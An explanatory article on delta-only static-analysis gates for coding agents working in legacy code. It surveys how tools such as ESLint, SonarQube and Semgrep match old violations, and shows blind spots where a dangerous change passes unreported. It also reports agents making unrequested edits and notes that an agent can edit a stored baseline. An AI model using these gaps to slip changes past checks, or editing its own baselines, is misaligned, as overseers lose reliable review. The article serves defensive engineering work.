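# Delta-only monitoring of coding agents: what a check for new violations misses in legacy code

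## What is delta-only monitoring, and why do teams use it?

Delta-only monitoring checks each change to a team's software against a stored list of the rule violations the code already contains, and reports or blocks only violations that are not on the list. Engineers use "delta" to mean a difference. Teams of human programmers adopted the practice to cope with old projects full of known faults. It matters in a new way now that coding agents, language models that edit software with little supervision, write many of the changes to those projects.

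People or models write a program as source code, text that a computer then translates or runs. Static analysis inspects that text automatically, without running the program. It is done by a checker (or "linter", if its checks are simple), which applies a set of rules. Some rules cover style, such as how to name things, and others cover mistakes that crash a program or let an attacker in. A violation is a place where the checker reports a broken rule, and the report itself is a warning. Checkers use approximations, so some warnings are false positives. For example, a checker may warn of a division by zero on a path that the program can never take.

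Programmers keep source code in a repository, which also holds its history. A commit is one recorded set of edits. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into the project's main version, and colleagues can comment on it before the merge. Facebook calls roughly the same thing a "diff", and Google calls it a "changelist". Many teams also run automatic checks on every pull request. A gate is a check that a change must pass before the merge.

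A coding agent can do most of this work itself. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) describes how these agents read a repository, edit files, run commands and commit the result.

### One rule and 1,000 violations

Suppose a company has a ten-year-old JavaScript project, and its engineers decide to ban `var`, an outdated keyword for declaring variables. They turn on the rule in ESLint, a popular JavaScript checker, and find 1,000 violations. If the whole project has to pass the rule before anyone can merge, all work is blocked until somebody fixes all 1,000. If the engineers turn the rule off again, somebody will probably add another violation by next week.

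ESLint's documentation page *Bulk Suppressions* describes a command that writes the existing violations to a file, which the team commits along with the code. ESLint then enforces the rule for new code but does not report the recorded violations. The file is a baseline, a stored record of the violations accepted at a given time, which the tool compares with later code. The 1,000 entries are now grandfathered violations, meaning the team tolerates them because they existed when it made the baseline. The team may never have checked whether any of them are harmless.

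*Bulk Suppressions*, an article by Yang on TikTok's developer site, gives the same routine for a codebase with thousands of old violations: start from a main version with no reported violations, enable the new rules, record every violation that appears, and merge. Yang kept the record in a separate file instead of using the usual suppression comment next to each offending line. Yang wanted reviewers to ask for a justification whenever they saw such a comment, and thousands of machine-written ones would have led them to stop checking.

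Now someone asks a coding agent to add a discount field to the checkout page. The agent edits a file that holds 40 of the grandfathered violations and writes two new lines that use `var`. A full scan would find 1,002 violations. If B is the baseline and A is the set of violations after the change, the gate reports only A \ B, the two violations in A that are not in B. The agent corrects both lines, and the gate passes. The gate never reports the other 1,000 violations, including the 40 in the file the agent edited.

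A ratchet is a gate that lets the accepted number of violations fall but not rise. If the agent had also removed 30 old uses of `var`, a ratchet would lower the limit to 970 and fail the next change that raised the count to 971. ESLint has a mild form of this. After someone fixes a recorded violation, ESLint exits with an error until someone deletes the leftover entry.

Confusingly, people also use "ratcheting" to mean that the accepted number of violations rises. Suppose the limit is 1,000, an agent adds 12 violations, and someone replaces the stored baseline with the current state of the code (re-baselining). The limit is now 1,012, and a month later it is 1,030. The 30 extra violations are called ratcheted violations. They were accepted because the limit was raised, which a ratchet is meant to prevent.

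### What happened at Facebook and Google

The best argument for leaving 1,000 known violations alone, negligent as that sounds, comes from what happened when two large companies asked their programmers to fix existing ones.

Facebook built Infer to check code for crashes, memory errors and similar faults. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, a 2019 article by members of the company's static analysis teams, describes Infer's first deployment. Infer ran every night on the entire Android codebase. The team reviewed the output by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, but almost none of those developers acted on them. False positives were not the obvious reason, since the team thought it had kept the false positive rate below 20%.

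The team then ran the same analysis on each diff sent to code review, posted the results as review comments, and by default reported only issues that the diff introduced. The fix rate rose from near zero to over 70%. When Facebook released Infer to the public, it gave a recent fix rate of around 80%.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. Switching from one problem to an unrelated one is slow and disruptive, whereas an author in code review already has the change in mind. Old faults are also hard to assign, because the person who caused one may have left the company, and whoever gets it instead may never have worked on that code.

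This was a change of practice, not an experiment, and the less successful approach covered only a couple of dozen issues. The change also affected when the warning arrived, where it appeared, and whether the fault was new, all at once. A new fault reported in a nightly list might have fared just as badly. The gap is so large that it must have a real cause, but warning people while they are still working on the code explains it at least as well as warning them only about new faults.

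According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a 2018 article, the company began in 2006 by running a Java checker called FindBugs every night and posting the results on a dashboard. Few engineers visited the dashboard, and those who did found it distracting to have to separate new issues from existing ones. In May 2009, Google held a company-wide week in which hundreds of engineers worked on the FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746, and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Lack of attention was therefore not the only obstacle, since engineers who did look at old warnings left most of the faults in place, whether by choice or by default.

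Another argument for delta-only monitoring is that warnings about old code are worth less on average, because of what the Google article calls the "survivor effect". By the time code has been in use for a while, tests, reviews and crashes have exposed many of its worst faults, and those that remain are less serious. Google surveyed developers who had met certain errors while compiling new code and others who had received patches for the same errors in existing code. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems, and the second group 21%. I think this is a better argument than distraction, but it holds only for faults that tend to show themselves. A security hole can survive in old code because no attacker has found it yet.

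Google eventually built Tricorder, a platform that runs many checkers on each changelist and posts their warnings in code review. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues report in *Tricorder* (2015) that it shows most checks' results only on changed lines, to keep them relevant to the review. They made exceptions where a change causes a fault on a line it does not touch. For instance, deleting the only code that used a variable can leave a useless declaration on an unchanged line. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and a checker goes on probation if its rate of "Not useful" clicks reaches 10%. Across Tricorder the rate was typically around 5%.

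Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day at that time, compared with 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. The ratio of 716 to 93,000 is not a fix rate, because most findings fell on unchanged lines, where the review tool did not display them, and many authors corrected their code before a reviewer could click. The low number of "Not useful" clicks is evidence that people seldom objected to the warnings they saw.

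Old code also benefited. After Tricorder began to show a check for a redundant call in C++ programs, the number of violations in Google's whole codebase fell. Sadowski and colleagues attribute this to developers who learned the pattern, stopped producing it and cleaned up existing cases elsewhere. For checks that needed more complicated repairs, the count only levelled off. Agents may not learn from a check in the same way because, unlike a developer, an agent that starts each task afresh will not remember last week's review comment unless somebody writes the lesson into its instructions.

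Both companies kept checking old code. Facebook's security checker, Zoncolan, examines every diff and also scans the full codebase of more than 100 million lines for security engineers, who see all the alarms. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that over six months Zoncolan stopped 211 severe issues in diffs and found 122 in already merged code. If Zoncolan had checked only diffs, Facebook would have missed more than a third of these issues.

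For its most dependable checks, Google eliminated the backlog. Its engineers generated patches for every existing violation, sent them to the teams that owned the code, and only then made the rule a compile error, so a violation stops the program from building. The Google article calls this a way to "ratchet" quality, and here the number of accepted violations starts at zero. Of the surveyed developers who received such patches, 2% complained about busywork.

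### What it costs to read the backlog

A team that cannot generate patches for everything has to pay people to read warnings, many of which may be false alarms. The literature review *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) found that over two-thirds of the papers it covered report false positives as a recurring complaint of developers. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) collected warnings from 500 popular C projects and found 1,889 that called for action and 39,052 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in twenty was useful.

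In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 433 alarms at the Chinese company Tencent that developers and reviewers had checked by hand. Of these, 328 (about 76%) were false, and each alarm took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect. At those rates, 1,000 warnings would take one person 170 to 330 hours, or roughly four to eight working weeks, and three-quarters of that time would be spent on false alarms. Warnings from a ban on `var` would be much faster to check, since Tencent's alarms concerned subtler problems such as null pointers and divisions by zero.

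The two new violations from the checkout page would be somewhere in that pile. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that when signals accumulate like this, an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and noisy, low-priority ones make an important one hard to notice. A gate that reports only the two new violations avoids this problem.

Yang points out that changing old files can also break things that work, is costly, and is often not a business priority. If a team requires everyone who touches a file to clean it up, authors have to edit code they may not understand as part of a change meant for something else.

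### When the author is an agent

Much of this reasoning is about people. A language model does not need half an hour to get back into a problem, and an agent's work depends little on who wrote the code or whether that person has left. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of the case for using delta-only monitoring on agents and undermines another part.

Agent builders adopted the idea early, on a very small scale. In *SWE-agent* (2024), a system for automated software engineering, the edit command runs a linter after each edit. If the edit introduces a syntax error, the command reverts the edit and shows the error along with the code before and after. Otherwise, it shows no message.

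The clearest recent evidence on feedback comes from Wynter, who planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Three Claude models of different sizes each worked on every request ten times. In five runs they worked alone, with an instruction to review the change and fix any problems it introduced. In the other five they had findings from an external checker that gave the location and the goal of each repair. With the findings, the share of runs with a successful repair that compiled and kept the feature rose from 26% to 69% for the small model, from 46% to 90% for the medium one and from 45% to 93% for the large one.

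Five more pull requests in the study contained no defect. Agents working alone usually edited the code anyway, but agents with the checker, which had nothing actionable to report on those requests, made no code edits. This suggests that short, specific feedback helped the agents stay on task.

The study is limited because Wynter's company sells the checker, and because the two groups of agents received different instructions as well as different information. More importantly, Wynter did not test a third group of agents that received the new findings mixed with hundreds of old ones. The result therefore shows that giving agents findings with their locations helps, but not that adding old findings would have hurt.

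The evidence for that is indirect. Agents already make changes nobody asked for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measured unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of coding cases, and edits to unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management cases. Those are the worst rates among the agents tested. Still, giving such an agent a list of 1,000 faults outside its task seems to invite more unrequested changes.

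Models do break code when they clean it up. *LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models short working programs and a list of each program's warnings, and asked for versions with fewer warnings and the same behaviour. The two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, removed most of the warnings but broke over 31% of the programs. Even in the programs that still worked, they added new warnings equal to 6 or 7% of the original number. The test was harder than ordinary agent work because each model had a single attempt and could not run the tests, but easier because the programs averaged 61 lines. An agent with a test suite should do better, but plenty of legacy code has no adequate test suite.

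Noise may also make agents' pull requests less likely to be merged, though the evidence is weak. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 of these pull requests and found that teams merged 45% of those reviewed only by automated reviewers, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. The paper attributes the lower rate to comments that gave developers little to act on. Teams may equally have reserved human reviewers for the changes they cared about.

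A gate for new violations would certainly find some in code written by agents. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran the checker SonarQube on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and counted only the new issues. They found new issues in 190 of the fixes, about 16%. The share varied from 13% for OpenAI's Codex to 53% for Claude Code, but the Claude Code figure is based on only 15 pull requests, and the study has no human comparison group. All of these fixes had already passed whatever review their projects had.

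The claim that nobody can afford to read the backlog does not carry over well. Du and colleagues also had language models sort the Tencent alarms, which took 2 to 110 seconds and cost 0.1 to 12 cents per alarm. At those rates, sorting 1,000 warnings would cost between $1 and $120. The best method, which combined a model with static analysis, eliminated 94 to 98% of the false positives and kept most of the real bugs. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) goes further by scanning the whole project and having an agent classify and repair the existing warnings.

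There is still a good argument for keeping old violations out of an agent's way while it adds a discount field, mainly because fixing them would widen the scope of the change and risk breaking something. The argument for never looking at them is now much weaker, because it rested on how much human attention the fixes required, though people still have to review the repairs.

### What decides whether the practice is safe

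In the checkout example, everything went well because several things were true that nobody checked.

The tool correctly identified the 1,000 old violations as old and the two new ones as new. But matching current violations to recorded ones can fail. If the agent had moved a function to another file, the gate might have reported the function's old violations as new, or accepted a new violation because it resembled a recorded one.

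Delta-only monitoring assumes that the violations it grandfathers are harmless, or at least no more harmful after a change than before it. That is a reasonable assumption for a ban on `var`. With a rule about untrusted input, however, an agent could connect a new page to an old, faulty function and expose the fault to the public without adding a violation.

Over months, the total of 1,000 recorded violations may shrink, stay the same or grow to 1,030, depending on what people and agents do with the record. A gate that checks one change at a time can pass every change while the total grows.

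Finally, a team has to decide who may approve additions to the baseline. Wynter made the projects' rule files read-only for the agents. By default, ESLint stores its record as an ordinary file in the project root, so an agent with permission to edit the repository can also edit the record.

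## How does a tool decide that a violation is old?

Subtracting the old violations from the current ones, A \ B, sounds trivial, but a violation has no serial number that it keeps from one version of the code to the next. A checker typically outputs a rule, a file, a line number and a message, and an edit can alter all of these except the rule. Every tool therefore needs a test for sameness. Write m(a, b) for "the current violation a counts as the same as the baseline entry b". The gate then reports

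New = { a ∈ A : no b ∈ B satisfies m(a, b) }.

Most tools reduce each violation to a key, such as its file and rule, and compare the keys. Several violations can share a key, so the tool also has to count them. If a key has n_B violations in the baseline and n_A in the current code, the tool can report at most n_A − n_B as new, and none if n_A ≤ n_B.

The test can go wrong in two ways. In a miss, a new violation matches an old entry and the gate lets it through. In noise, an old violation matches no entry and the gate reports it as new. Keys with little detail tend to cause misses, while detailed keys tend to cause noise. If the key were the rule alone, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) could not change the key, but a new violation anywhere could match the entry for an old one anywhere else. If the key included the exact line number, adding a blank line at the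 top of a file would make every violation below it look new.

Noise is annoying, but at least somebody sees it. Nobody sees a miss.

### Counts per file

ESLint records old violations by file and rule. For example, it might record that `src/file2.js` has two violations of `no-unused-expressions`, but not where they are or what they look like.

Suppose `checkout.js` runs on a shop's server and contains two calls to `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. ESLint has a rule against `eval`, and the team has recorded a count of 2 existing violations for the file. Both calls are harmless because they run fixed text that a programmer typed years ago. While adding the discount field, a coding agent deletes one of the calls and writes another, which runs a discount formula sent with the customer's order. An attacker can now send the server a program instead of a formula. The file still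 has two violations of the rule, so n_A − n_B = 0 and the gate passes.

If the agent had kept both old calls and added the dangerous one, the count would be three, and ESLint would show all three. In an example from ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions*, a file goes from two recorded violations to five, and the developer sees all five. The record does not track individual lines, so it cannot be used to tell reliably which violations are new, and ESLint's developers preferred showing them all to guessing.

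ESLint can therefore report old violations along with new ones. When the agent added two uses of `var` to a file with 40 grandfathered ones, A \ B contained two violations, but ESLint would list all 42. The agent would have to compare the list with its own edit to find the two it wrote. If it fixed everything on the list instead, it would make the unrequested changes that delta-only monitoring was supposed to prevent.

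### Scopes, messages and whole files

Rush Stack, a family of tools for large JavaScript repositories, uses a different key in the record that Yang described on TikTok for Developers. According to Microsoft's *@rushstack/eslint-patch*, each entry holds a rule, a file and a scope, such as `.ExampleClass.exampleMethod`, which the tool builds from the names of the structures around the violation. An entry has no count and turns the rule off throughout that scope.

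If the agent writes its dangerous `eval` in a function that had no violation of the rule, Rush Stack reports that call and nothing else, which is better than ESLint does. If the new call is in the same function as an old one, Rush Stack reports nothing, and the agent did not even need to delete the old call. It could add ten more. This is a serious weakness when somebody asks an agent to extend an old function, since that function is exactly where the rule is off. (An entry also stays in force after somebody fixes the violation, until the team prunes the record, as Rush Stack's *@rushstack/eslint-bulk* recommends.)

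PHPStan, a checker for PHP, also compares the text of the warning. PHPStan's *The Baseline* shows entries made of a message pattern, a count and a path. One entry accepts two occurrences of a message about an unused variable, `$container`, in one file. If an agent fixes one of those and creates the same fault with a variable named `$request`, PHPStan reports it because the message is different. The `eval` swap would still pass if the rule produced the same message for every call, because the count would not have changed.

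PHPStan is stricter than ESLint about the wording of a violation and about as strict about counts. According to PHPStan's *Error Identifier*, the checker reports an error when a pattern occurs more or fewer times than the count in the baseline. The patterns are based on error messages, which contain names from the code. If a developer renames `$container`, the old violations no longer match their baseline entry, and PHPStan reports both the violations and the unmatched entry. Newer baselines also record the kind of error for each entry. In Debian's *phpstan-baseline.neon*, which comes from a PHP library, the entries have labels such as `missingType.iterableValue` but still contain the full message, including method and parameter names.

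RuboCop, a checker for Ruby, has the coarsest key of the group. RuboCop's *Auto-generating Configuration* describes a command that writes a "todo" file, which by default lists the files to exclude from each rule. RuboCop then doesn't report any new violations of a rule that an agent adds to a file excluded from it. If a rule would need more than 15 files excluded, the command turns it off for the whole project, unless the team changes that limit.

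That default matters for legacy code, where old violations rarely stay within 15 files. A team with 1,000 violations spread over 200 files would generate the todo file, see the gate pass, and perhaps believe that the rule now applied to new code, when it applied to no code at all.

For rules about size, RuboCop instead raises the permitted maximum until no existing code exceeds it. It does not compare violations with each other. If the longest method has 80 lines, the limit becomes 80 for the whole project, and an agent can write a new method of 79 lines in a new file without a warning.

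### Fingerprints

Other tools try to recognise each violation by computing a fingerprint, a short identifier made from details such as the text of the offending line. They usually do this with a hash, a calculation that always gives the same output for the same text and almost certainly a different output for any other text.

Many checkers can write their results in a standard format called SARIF, which allows several fingerprints per result. According to GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning*, GitHub uses only one of them, a hash for the alert's main line, to recognise the same alert in successive scans. The rule and the file path must also stay the same. If a team uploads results through GitHub's API without fingerprints, it may see duplicate alerts for one problem.

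This method should catch the `eval` swap. The line with the customer's formula has different text from the line the agent deleted, so its hash is different and GitHub opens a new alert. The method's weakness is that a harmless change to an old offending line can also change the hash.

SonarQube tries to get around that problem with fallback rules. Sonar, the company that makes it, documents the procedure for the 2026.5 version of its server. For each file, SonarQube first checks whether somebody has renamed it. It then compares the issues in the current analysis with those in the previous one. Issues from different rules never match. Issues from the same rule match if any one of these conditions holds:

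- The first line of each issue has the same text, ignoring spaces.
- The issues are on the same line number and have the same message.
- The surrounding block of code has moved within the file, and the issues are on the same line of the block and have the same message.

The second condition is useful when a programmer renames a variable on an offending line, but it can also let the swap go undetected. Suppose the agent edits the existing `eval` line so that it runs the customer's formula, instead of deleting that line and writing a new `eval` elsewhere. The rule and the line number are the same, and the message probably is too if the rule words it generically. By the documented procedure, SonarQube would treat the dangerous call as the old issue. If the agent put the new call on a different line, outside any moved block, SonarQube would recognise it as new.

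Roland (2017), a SonarQube user, describes a more extreme case in *Unexpected issue lifecycle behaviour*, a thread on the tool's mailing list. Roland tested a short Java method that contained an overlong line and an unexplained number, marked both violations "Won't Fix", and then replaced the body of the method with unrelated code that had its own overlong line and unexplained number. SonarQube showed no new issues. It had attached both old decisions to the new code, although the line numbers, the text and at least one of the messages had changed.

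A Sonar employee at first compared such reports to Bigfoot, because there had been scattered sightings over the years but no proof. Roland then built a small project that reproduced the problem. A Sonar developer used it to find what they called "a nasty bug" and announced a fix for version 7.0. The published description of the algorithm was also out of date and omitted two of the matching steps. The diagnosis came ten months after Roland's first message, even though Roland knew exactly which violations should have appeared. This is one bug in an old version, so it doesn't show how common misses are, but it suggests that a team could have them for years without knowing.

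It is easier to notice when a tool reports an old violation as new. In a post on Sonar's forum, *SonarQube Detect Old Issues As New Issues When Class Was Changed*, a user reports that adding the word `final` to a class made an old issue appear as new on the branch. The pull request analysis did not show the issue, but it appeared on the main branch after the merge.

SonarQube also dates issues that have no match in the previous analysis. If the repository's history is available, it gives each one the date of the last commit that changed its line. An issue on a line that nobody has touched for three years therefore counts as old, even if SonarQube has only just found it. This is meant to stop a new rule or an upgraded checker from flooding developers with warnings about code they did not write.

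### Comparing two commits

A team can also do without a stored list. Semgrep, which searches code for patterns, has a `--baseline-commit` option that shows only the results absent from a chosen earlier commit. In a pull request, that is normally the commit where the branch split off from the main branch. Nobody can edit the record separately from the code, because the old code is the record. But once somebody merges a new violation, it becomes part of the baseline.

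In automatic checks, Semgrep treats two findings as the same if they share a rule, a file path, the lines of code involved and an index that distinguishes identical findings in one file. In the `eval` swap, the deleted call and the new one have different text, so Semgrep reports the new, dangerous call as the only new finding.

For findings that it tracks over many scans, Semgrep uses a looser fingerprint. It takes the rule's pattern, fills in the values from the code, and hashes the result together with the path and the rule's name. In the documentation's example, the rule looks for a value that one function reads and another later receives, with anything in between. Inserting an unrelated line between the two calls does not change the fingerprint, so the finding stays old. This is a sensible way to ignore irrelevant edits, but it depends on how the rule is written. If a pattern matched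 any call to `eval` without capturing its argument, every call in a file would have the same hash and only the index would tell them apart. After the swap there would again be two findings, numbered 0 and 1, so the fingerprint would work no better than a count.

### Renamed files and moved functions

Nearly all of these keys include the file path, so they may stop matching when somebody reorganises a project. The table shows the expected effect on old violations when an agent renames a file or moves a function into another existing file. Sonar, GitHub and Semgrep document the effect of renaming a file. The other entries are inferences from what each tool stores.

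| Tool | The agent renames the file | The agent moves a function to another file |
|---|---|---|
| ESLint | All its old violations appear as new | All violations of that rule in the receiving file appear |
| Rush Stack | They appear as new until somebody updates the record | The moved violations appear as new |
| PHPStan | They appear as new, and the old entries cause errors | The same |
| RuboCop | They appear as new, unless the rule is off everywhere | They stay hidden if the receiving file is excluded |
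| SonarQube | They stay old if SonarQube recognises the renaming | They appear as new |
| GitHub | The old alerts close and new ones open | The same |
| Semgrep | The old findings count as removed and new ones appear | The old findings count as fixed and new ones appear |

Semgrep may do better than this in a pull request. Version 0.115.0 changed how Semgrep treats renamed files when it compares code with an earlier commit (Semgrep, 2022).

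Moving a function can hide new violations as well as cause false alarms. If both `eval` calls are moved out of `checkout.js`, ESLint's record still allows two violations in that file. If an agent moves the old calls out and writes two new ones there in the same edit, the count stays at 2, so the gate flags the harmless old calls in the receiving file and accepts the new ones in `checkout.js`.

### How often trackers get it wrong

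None of this documentation gives an error rate. Researchers have measured error rates, mostly for tracking methods more elaborate than a count or a path.

*A Better Approach to Track the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (Li, 2021) examined two Java checkers, PMD and Spotbugs, on four large open-source projects (JClouds, Kafka, Spring Boot and Guava). An existing tracking method, which Li treated as the state of the art, compared successive commits and labelled 3,452 warnings as resolved or new. Li reports that 66.9% of those labels were correct (the method's precision), although the paper's count of 1,178 wrong labels gives 65.9%. An improved method reached 90.0% precision.

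*Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (Li and Yang, 2022), the extended version of the study, covers almost the same number of warnings, 3,451, and explains where the errors came from. It also distinguishes warnings that somebody fixed from those that disappeared for another reason, such as deleted code. On this harder test, the older method scored 64.4% and the improved method, StaticTracker, scored 90.3%.

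Only the "new" labels matter for a gate. The older method labelled 1,445 warnings as new, but 446 of them (31%) had been there before the commit. StaticTracker labelled 1,072 as new, of which 76 (7%) had been there before. Both methods produced 2,224 correct labels of all kinds, so the whole improvement came from producing fewer false ones.

The older method tries four tests in order and accepts the first match. It looks for a warning with identical details, then one at nearly the same place after allowing for inserted and deleted lines, then one with identical code, and finally one with similar surrounding text. Li and Yang describe a file with three similar warnings on lines 201, 203 and 205. A commit inserts four lines above them, so they move to 205, 207 and 209. The method pairs the old line 205 with the new line 205, which is really the warning from 201. Two old warnings then seem to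 have vanished and two seem to be new, although the commit changed none of the three lines.

Such shifts accounted for 366 of the 1,174 old warnings that the method had mislabelled. Refactoring, mainly the renaming of classes, methods and variables, accounted for 437. Another 285 came from other drastic changes, and 86 from compiler-generated names, which may change each time the code is compiled.

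StaticTracker handles shifts by first collecting all plausible pairs. It gives each pair one point for every test it passes, then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items to one another, to find the best overall set of pairs. To handle refactoring, it runs a separate program, RefactoringMiner, to detect 22 relevant kinds of change, then translates the old warning's details into the new names before comparing. On a further sample of 2,014 commits, 794 of the 837 warnings that StaticTracker labelled as new were actually new (about 95%).

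These studies provide little evidence about misses. Li and Yang sampled warnings that the older method had labelled as removed or new, so their sample would usually leave out any new warning that the method had wrongly matched to an old one. In one row of their results, for Spotbugs on Kafka, the older method correctly identified 123 new warnings and StaticTracker only 119. A current warning that is not labelled as new must have been matched to an old one, so StaticTracker apparently missed four violations that the older method had caught. That is a small loss for so much less noise, but more generous matching can be expected to cause such misses.

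*A Study of Static Warning Cascading Tools (Experience Paper)* (Guo, Joshy and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring misses. It compares three tools for matching warnings in C programs. SCALe compares lines of text, GumTree compares the grammatical structure of the code, and Hydrogen compares the order in which the program can execute its statements. The study used 96 pairs of small test programs with known bugs. In 57 pairs, the second program was a refactored version with the same bug, and each tool matched the warning in 54 to 56 of them.

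In the other 39 pairs the second program contained a fix, so the old warning should have matched nothing. Hydrogen got all 39 right and GumTree 33, but SCALe got only 8. In the remaining 31 cases, by the study's criteria, SCALe paired the old warning with some other warning in the fixed program. The same thing happens in the `eval` swap, where a violation disappears and the tool matches its entry to something else. A gate would have missed something only if that other warning was new, and Guo and colleagues did not record whether it was.

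The ranking changed on 12 pairs of versions of real programs, including the search tool grep. Hydrogen correctly matched all 132 of the persisting warnings that the researchers inspected, while SCALe and GumTree each matched 99. On 120 warnings that had gone away, SCALe was correct on 112, GumTree on 91 and Hydrogen on 85. The 112 may be unreliable, because one row of the results lists 24 correct answers out of 21 for SCALe. Even so, no tool was best at both tasks, and a tool's results on small test programs were a poor guide to its results on real ones.

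The failures had ordinary causes. SCALe lost track of a warning in grep because somebody had added the keyword `register` to several declarations above it. Hydrogen lost track of one when a programmer replaced the function `fprintf` with `checked_fprintf`. GumTree matched code in one function to similar code in an unrelated function.

### What this means for a large refactoring by an agent

These measurements come from ordinary version histories and test programs, not from changes written by coding agents. The programs are in Java and C, and the studies did not test ESLint's counts or Rush Stack's scopes. So the figures cannot give an error rate for an agent that splits a 3,000-line file into ten smaller ones, but they indicate which way the errors would go.

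Most commits don't change most warnings, so matching looks easier than it is. In one JClouds commit, 3,137 of the 3,163 matches that the older method made for Spotbugs were between warnings with identical details. A large refactoring removes these easy cases by changing paths, class names and line numbers together, so hundreds of old violations have to go through the matching tests that cause most of the errors. Detecting the refactoring helps, but of the 75 remaining StaticTracker errors that Li and Yang inspected, 32 came from refactorings that RefactoringMiner missed. In one of them, a programmer had renamed `ThrowingFuture` to `UncheckedThrowingFuture`.

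Precision depends on how many old violations a change disturbs, so a precision of 90% does not guarantee that nine in ten reported violations will be new. Suppose an agent moves code that contains 1,000 old violations and adds one new one, and the tracker correctly matches 95% of the old ones. The gate reports 51 violations, of which one is new, so its precision is about 2%. An agent or reviewer who checks the first few and finds only old violations has good reason to stop, and may be tempted to regenerate the baseline, which would accept the new violation along with the 50 old ones.

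Misses should become more likely too, at least with tools that have loose fallback rules. A refactoring leaves many old entries without an obvious match, and such a tool may pair any of them with a new violation of the same rule that happens to be on the right line. Roland's rewritten method showed this on a very small scale, with two unmatched entries and two new violations.

ESLint compares counts, so an agent can rename every function in a file and reverse their order without triggering a report, as long as the number of violations per rule stays the same. A team that finds fingerprints too noisy during a refactoring may prefer this. But a large rewrite inside one file also gives an agent the most opportunities to replace one violation with another of the same rule, which a count cannot detect.

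## What can go wrong in old code that a check of new violations does not report?

Suppose a team's tracker never confused an old violation with a new one, so its gate reported exactly A \ B. A coding agent could still make the shop's server unsafe without triggering a report.

### An old function gets a new caller

The shop's project has a function that packs a report into a zip file. Only a nightly job calls it:

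```js
// reports.js, written years ago
function exportReport(name) {
  exec("zip " + name + ".zip " + name + ".csv");
}

exportReport("monthly");
```

`exec` passes text to the operating system as a command. The team's checker has a rule against commands that contain variables, so the `exec` line is a violation, which the team has recorded in the baseline. A reviewer could reasonably have considered the line harmless, because the name is always "monthly".

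Then somebody asks an agent to let managers download reports from a web page:

```js
// routes.js, added by the agent
app.get("/export", (req, res) => {
  exportReport(req.query.name);
  res.send("Report ready");
});
```

`req.query.name` is text from the web address, so any visitor can change it. A visitor can now add a command after the report's name, and the server will run it. The agent's lines break no rule. The `exec` line has the same text in the same file, so a perfect tracker correctly pairs it with its old entry, and A \ B is empty. The same violation can now do far more harm, but none of the baselines described so far records how much harm a violation can do.

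Checkers that use data-flow analysis would detect this problem. They follow values through a program from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, where the program does something risky with it. For such a checker, the violation is the whole path from `req.query.name` to `exec`. That path did not exist before the agent's change, so the violation is new and belongs in A \ B.

Something similar happened in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a mistake that dates from 2003. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, one real slice has the same number as the marker. Attackers could not exploit the mistake until 2010, when somebody refactored the code and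 turned it into a vulnerability. Human review and fuzzing (feeding a program millions of random inputs to make it crash) then missed it for 16 years, until a model from the AI company Anthropic found it. Carlini and colleagues do not rate it as critical, since an attacker would struggle to do much with it.

Vulnerabilities often build up over several commits. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a large study of how vulnerabilities enter and leave code, found that on average at least four commits contribute to a vulnerability before it exists, often during maintenance work. A gate that judges each change separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. We can't tell from the average how often that happens, because some of those commits would have broken a rule on their own.

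### The warning is on a line that nobody changed

Many tools apply a second filter after the comparison with old code and report a new violation only if it is on a changed line.

GitHub's code scanning filters alerts this way. Until March 2023, it showed every alert unique to a pull request's branch. GitHub (2023) then restricted the display to alerts inside changed lines, so that authors would see only what was relevant to their change. Under the current rule, described in GitHub's *About code scanning alerts*, an alert appears in a pull request only if all the lines it identifies are in the diff. The alert for the new export page would identify the old `exec` line, so a reviewer would not see it in the pull request, even though the violation is new.

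Deletions are a harder case for such a filter. Suppose an agent tidies up a function and removes a conversion that looks redundant:

```diff
  let id = req.query.id;
- id = Number(id);
  db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + id);
```

The conversion ensures that only a number can reach the database. Without it, a visitor can send part of a database command and perhaps read other people's orders. A data-flow checker that recognised the conversion as a safeguard would now report the `db.query` line for the first time. But the agent didn't add or modify any line, so the warning would not be on a changed line.

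GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI*, a guide for teams that run CodeQL, GitHub's data-flow checker, on their own servers, confirms that the filter works this way. In its example diff, each added or modified line yields a range to check, and a deleted line yields none. If a pull request contains only deletions, the team has to supply a dummy range that matches no file, because an empty list would turn the filter off and CodeQL would report every alert in the codebase. A file that the agent has renamed without editing also yields no range.

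The guide's filter is looser than the display rule in one respect. It keeps a result if any of its locations, including related ones such as the source, is on a changed line. The export page would get through, since the agent wrote the line where the visitor's text enters. It would not get through if an old page had already read the name and the agent had added only the call:

```js
const name = req.query.name;   // old
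exportReport(name);            // new
```

An agent can create a vulnerability by connecting an old source to an old sink. GitHub's *CodeQL library for Java/Kotlin* documents that, in CodeQL's faster mode for pull requests, a query about untrusted file paths considers only data-flow paths with a source or a sink in the changed lines. The query therefore misses a path if the only new part is a call in the middle. This gap matters for agents that work on legacy code, because a sensible agent reuses existing functions instead of writing its own.

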